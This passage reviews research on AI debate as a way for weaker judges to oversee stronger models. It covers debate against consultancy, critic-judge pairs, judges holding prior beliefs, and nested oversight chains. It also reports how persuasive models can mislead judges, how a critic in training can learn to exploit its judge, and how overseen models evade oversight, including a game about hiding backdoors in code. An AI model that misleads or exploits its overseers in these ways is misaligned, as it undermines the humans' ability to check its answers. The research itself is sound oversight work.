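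Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could only confirm answers that come with a short proof. They treat this result as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

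The prime number example also assumes that the opponent can tell which half is wrong. In a long argument, the opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the faulty step. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

### Do more persuasive debaters mislead the judge?

The main counterexample to the warning about persuasive models is an earlier result, from the time of GPT-4-Turbo. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a judge answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Both could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which a single model argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer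 the other half.

The best AI judge was right 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges were right 60%, 78% and 88% of the time.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by having a model write several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model, which wasn't given the story, rated most convincing. Selecting answers by a judge's approval is supposed to make them worse. It did lower the judge's accuracy in consultancy, but in debate the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

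The method of scoring persuasiveness helps explain the difference. Khan and colleagues gave each model Elo ratings, as in chess, including one for arguing for right answers (*C*) and one for arguing for wrong answers (*I*). When a model debates a copy of itself, these ratings imply that the judge's accuracy is

1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

Accuracy therefore depends on the difference between the two ratings. A 200-point lead for the right answer corresponds to 76% accuracy. Accuracy wouldn't change if both ratings rose by the same amount, but in the experiment the rating for right answers rose faster.

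In consultancy, no opponent offsets a general rise in persuasiveness. The judge's accuracy is the average of the share of right answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. If better arguments raise its acceptance of right answers from 80% to 90% and of wrong answers from 50% to 75%, its accuracy falls from 65% to 57.5%. A consultant that always persuaded the judge would reduce accuracy to 50%.

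Conversations between people and AI models show the same risk. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models with no opponent argued equally well for truths and falsehoods when people had little confidence in their own answers. Arguments for falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. In one experiment, truth had a smaller advantage when the persuader was a model instead of a person, and the study suggests this advantage may shrink further as AI becomes more persuasive.

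Conditions in the study by Khan and colleagues favoured the truth. The judge could trust the marked quotes, and the researchers acknowledge that without them a debater could have invented a different story. Developers had also already trained the debater models to be fairly honest. When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater for the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotes. Even debaters with access to the story don't always help. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), earlier one- and two-turn debates on the same set of questions did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

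### What if the judge can already see the evidence?

The debaters knew more than the judge because they had read the story, not because they reasoned better. A judge overseeing a stronger model may see the same problem and answer as the critic but understand them less well.

Before their training experiment, Kenton and others tested debate under these conditions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the 2024 study found that without hidden information, debate was little better than having the judge answer the question directly. Debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model. So a good part of debate's success with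 the stories probably came from giving the judge relevant passages it couldn't otherwise read.

Elasky and colleagues looked for cases where debate still helps. In their version, a strong model solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker judge then rules on the solution. The comparison condition, consultancy, has no critic. The model doesn't have to defend an answer it considers wrong, which makes the comparison fairer to consultancy.

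The table shows the results for five pairs of models. The gain from adding a critic is in points of macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. The last column gives the percentage of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, first without a critic and then with one.

| Strong model / judge | Strong model solves (%) | Judge solves (%) | Gain from critic | Judge checked (%) |
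|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 67 → 53 |

The capability gap, measured by solve rates, doesn't explain the pattern. It was almost the same for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, yet the critic helped only the Qwen judge. It was largest for the Gemini pair, where the critic also helped. (The Qwen gain is less certain than the table suggests, because it fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.)

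Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verified its claims. Where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at this. Those judges also did their own checking less often when they had a critic, and tended to summarise the critic's argument instead. An opposing argument can therefore make a judge less careful. The experiment can't show how much each condition matters, because it had only five critic-judge pairs and both conditions failed together in two of them.

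Every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs where the critic didn't help. So debate can fail even when checking is easier than solving, which is the usual hope for weak judges. The critic also has to be better than the judge at checking, and a strong model that solves problems well may not be.

Without a critic, judges tended to approve wrong solutions, because hearing the model defend its work made them more likely to agree with it whether or not it was right. In the three successful pairs, adding a critic cut judges' approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant gave no similar benefit, so judges needed an objection more than extra text.

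In 94% to 99% of cases, judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict after reading only the critic's opening statement as after a full debate. A developer labelling answers could therefore save money by leaving out the rebuttals. But this result concerns single verdicts on fixed answers. In training, a critic can learn to exploit the judge, as one did in Google DeepMind's experiment.

### Judges who already believe the wrong answer

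Judges often come to a question with an opinion. Irving and colleagues worried that people would judge arguments by whether they already agreed with the conclusion. If so, there might be no rebuttal that could change a false belief.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of their 68 participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific sources. After a debate, participants judged 70.1% of claims correctly, up from 63.2% beforehand. After consultancy, they judged 60.0% correctly, slightly down from 61.4%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 5 for the sceptics, though the difference for the sceptics could be due to chance.

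The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would with a mostly reliable model. In the study, people reached the right answer 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would beat debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time.

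For training, though, the important figure is how much more often people approve right answers than wrong ones. In consultancy, people accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the right answer won about 70% of the time and the wrong one about 30%, a difference of 40 points. So debate would give a developer a clearer reward, even though a user might get more accurate answers from one good adviser.

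Carro and colleagues ran a similar experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy stayed roughly the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

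The rise is statistically significant, but it overstates how reliable people were after a debate. They started below the 50% that guessing would give, so some improvement was likely even if they had just guessed again. The percentages imply that only 92 people judged these debates, so the final figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Combining the verdicts of small groups, with more weight on confident members, gave a better result of 65.3%.

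Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is no better than guessing. These judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from a debate, and a skilled opponent could talk them out of a correct answer.

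Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. When they weren't assigned beliefs, GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B were both right about 70% of the time after a debate, which for Qwen was 19 points higher than after consultancy. Their debaters could cite sources the judge hadn't seen, while Carro and colleagues don't describe giving theirs any sources. This could explain the difference, although the topics and judges differed too.

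### Letting the debaters change their minds

In a standard debate, a model has to keep defending its answer even after its opponent has shown it to be wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the models concede. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the specific claim or step behind their disagreement. After each exchange, either can adopt the other's answer. The judge decides once they agree or run out of turns.

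The test used 620 expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, could answer only about 20% of them correctly by themselves. They were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution, and 57.0% of the time when they read each model's independent case, with no interaction between the models. With debate they did worse than in either of those conditions, and were right 49.2% of the time.

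On the hardest set of questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right only 33% to 44% of the time after a debate. One of the two models had the right answer, so choosing between them at random would have been right 50% of the time. Unless the judges often chose a third answer, the model with the wrong answer was winning most of the debates.

Compared with debate, disagreement resolution raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3 points on average but lowered stronger judges' accuracy by about 3 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from watching the conflict. They tested only one pair of debating models.

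The weakest judges may have gained because they rarely had to decide between answers themselves. The models almost always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases the researchers checked. The better model in each pair, working alone, was right on 64.6% of the questions on average, slightly more often than the judges were with disagreement resolution. The method therefore mostly replaces the judge's opinion with that of the stronger models.

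This is useful if those models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume, but it offers little protection if they aren't or if they share a mistake. If two models wrongly treat property taxes as state revenue, they will agree that the state is paying for the flood barrier, and the judge will approve.

### When does being persuasive go with being right?

In the study by Khan and colleagues, better debaters gained more from arguing for the truth than from arguing for a falsehood. This could happen because a skilled debater finds more evidence for a right answer and more flaws in a wrong one. This advantage depends on the judge recognising good evidence and real flaws. If the judge can't tell a true objection from an invented one, skill helps both sides equally. Results on the hardest questions in the study by Jiang and colleagues suggest that skill can even help the wrong side more.

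A growing capability gap makes this worse if the judge falls behind in what it can check. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* by Engels and others (2025) studies the gap most directly. According to Elasky and colleagues, it rated models with Elo scores in four games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over hidden backdoors in code, and war games. At the same gap in ratings, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but success rates fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

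Engels and others studied nested oversight, in which a model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one. Suppose, for illustration, that overseeing is easier than evading oversight by 400 Elo points. An overseer rated 400 points below its target succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. If the total gap is 800 points, the best chain has four steps and succeeds only 33% of the time.

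This assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently and that the overseer keeps the same advantage throughout. It also assumes that one rating can measure both how well a model oversees others and how well it evades oversight. Elasky and colleagues' results cast doubt on the last assumption, since the critic helped only one of two pairs with nearly identical gaps. Two judges with the same rating might differ greatly in whether they check what a critic tells them.

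Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for this before relying on debate. A developer can use problems with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. A judge would easily pass this test on the flood barrier summary. Developers most need help with open-ended research, but there may be no known answers to test with. A judge that checks a critic's claims about code also may not check claims about an experiment's design as well.
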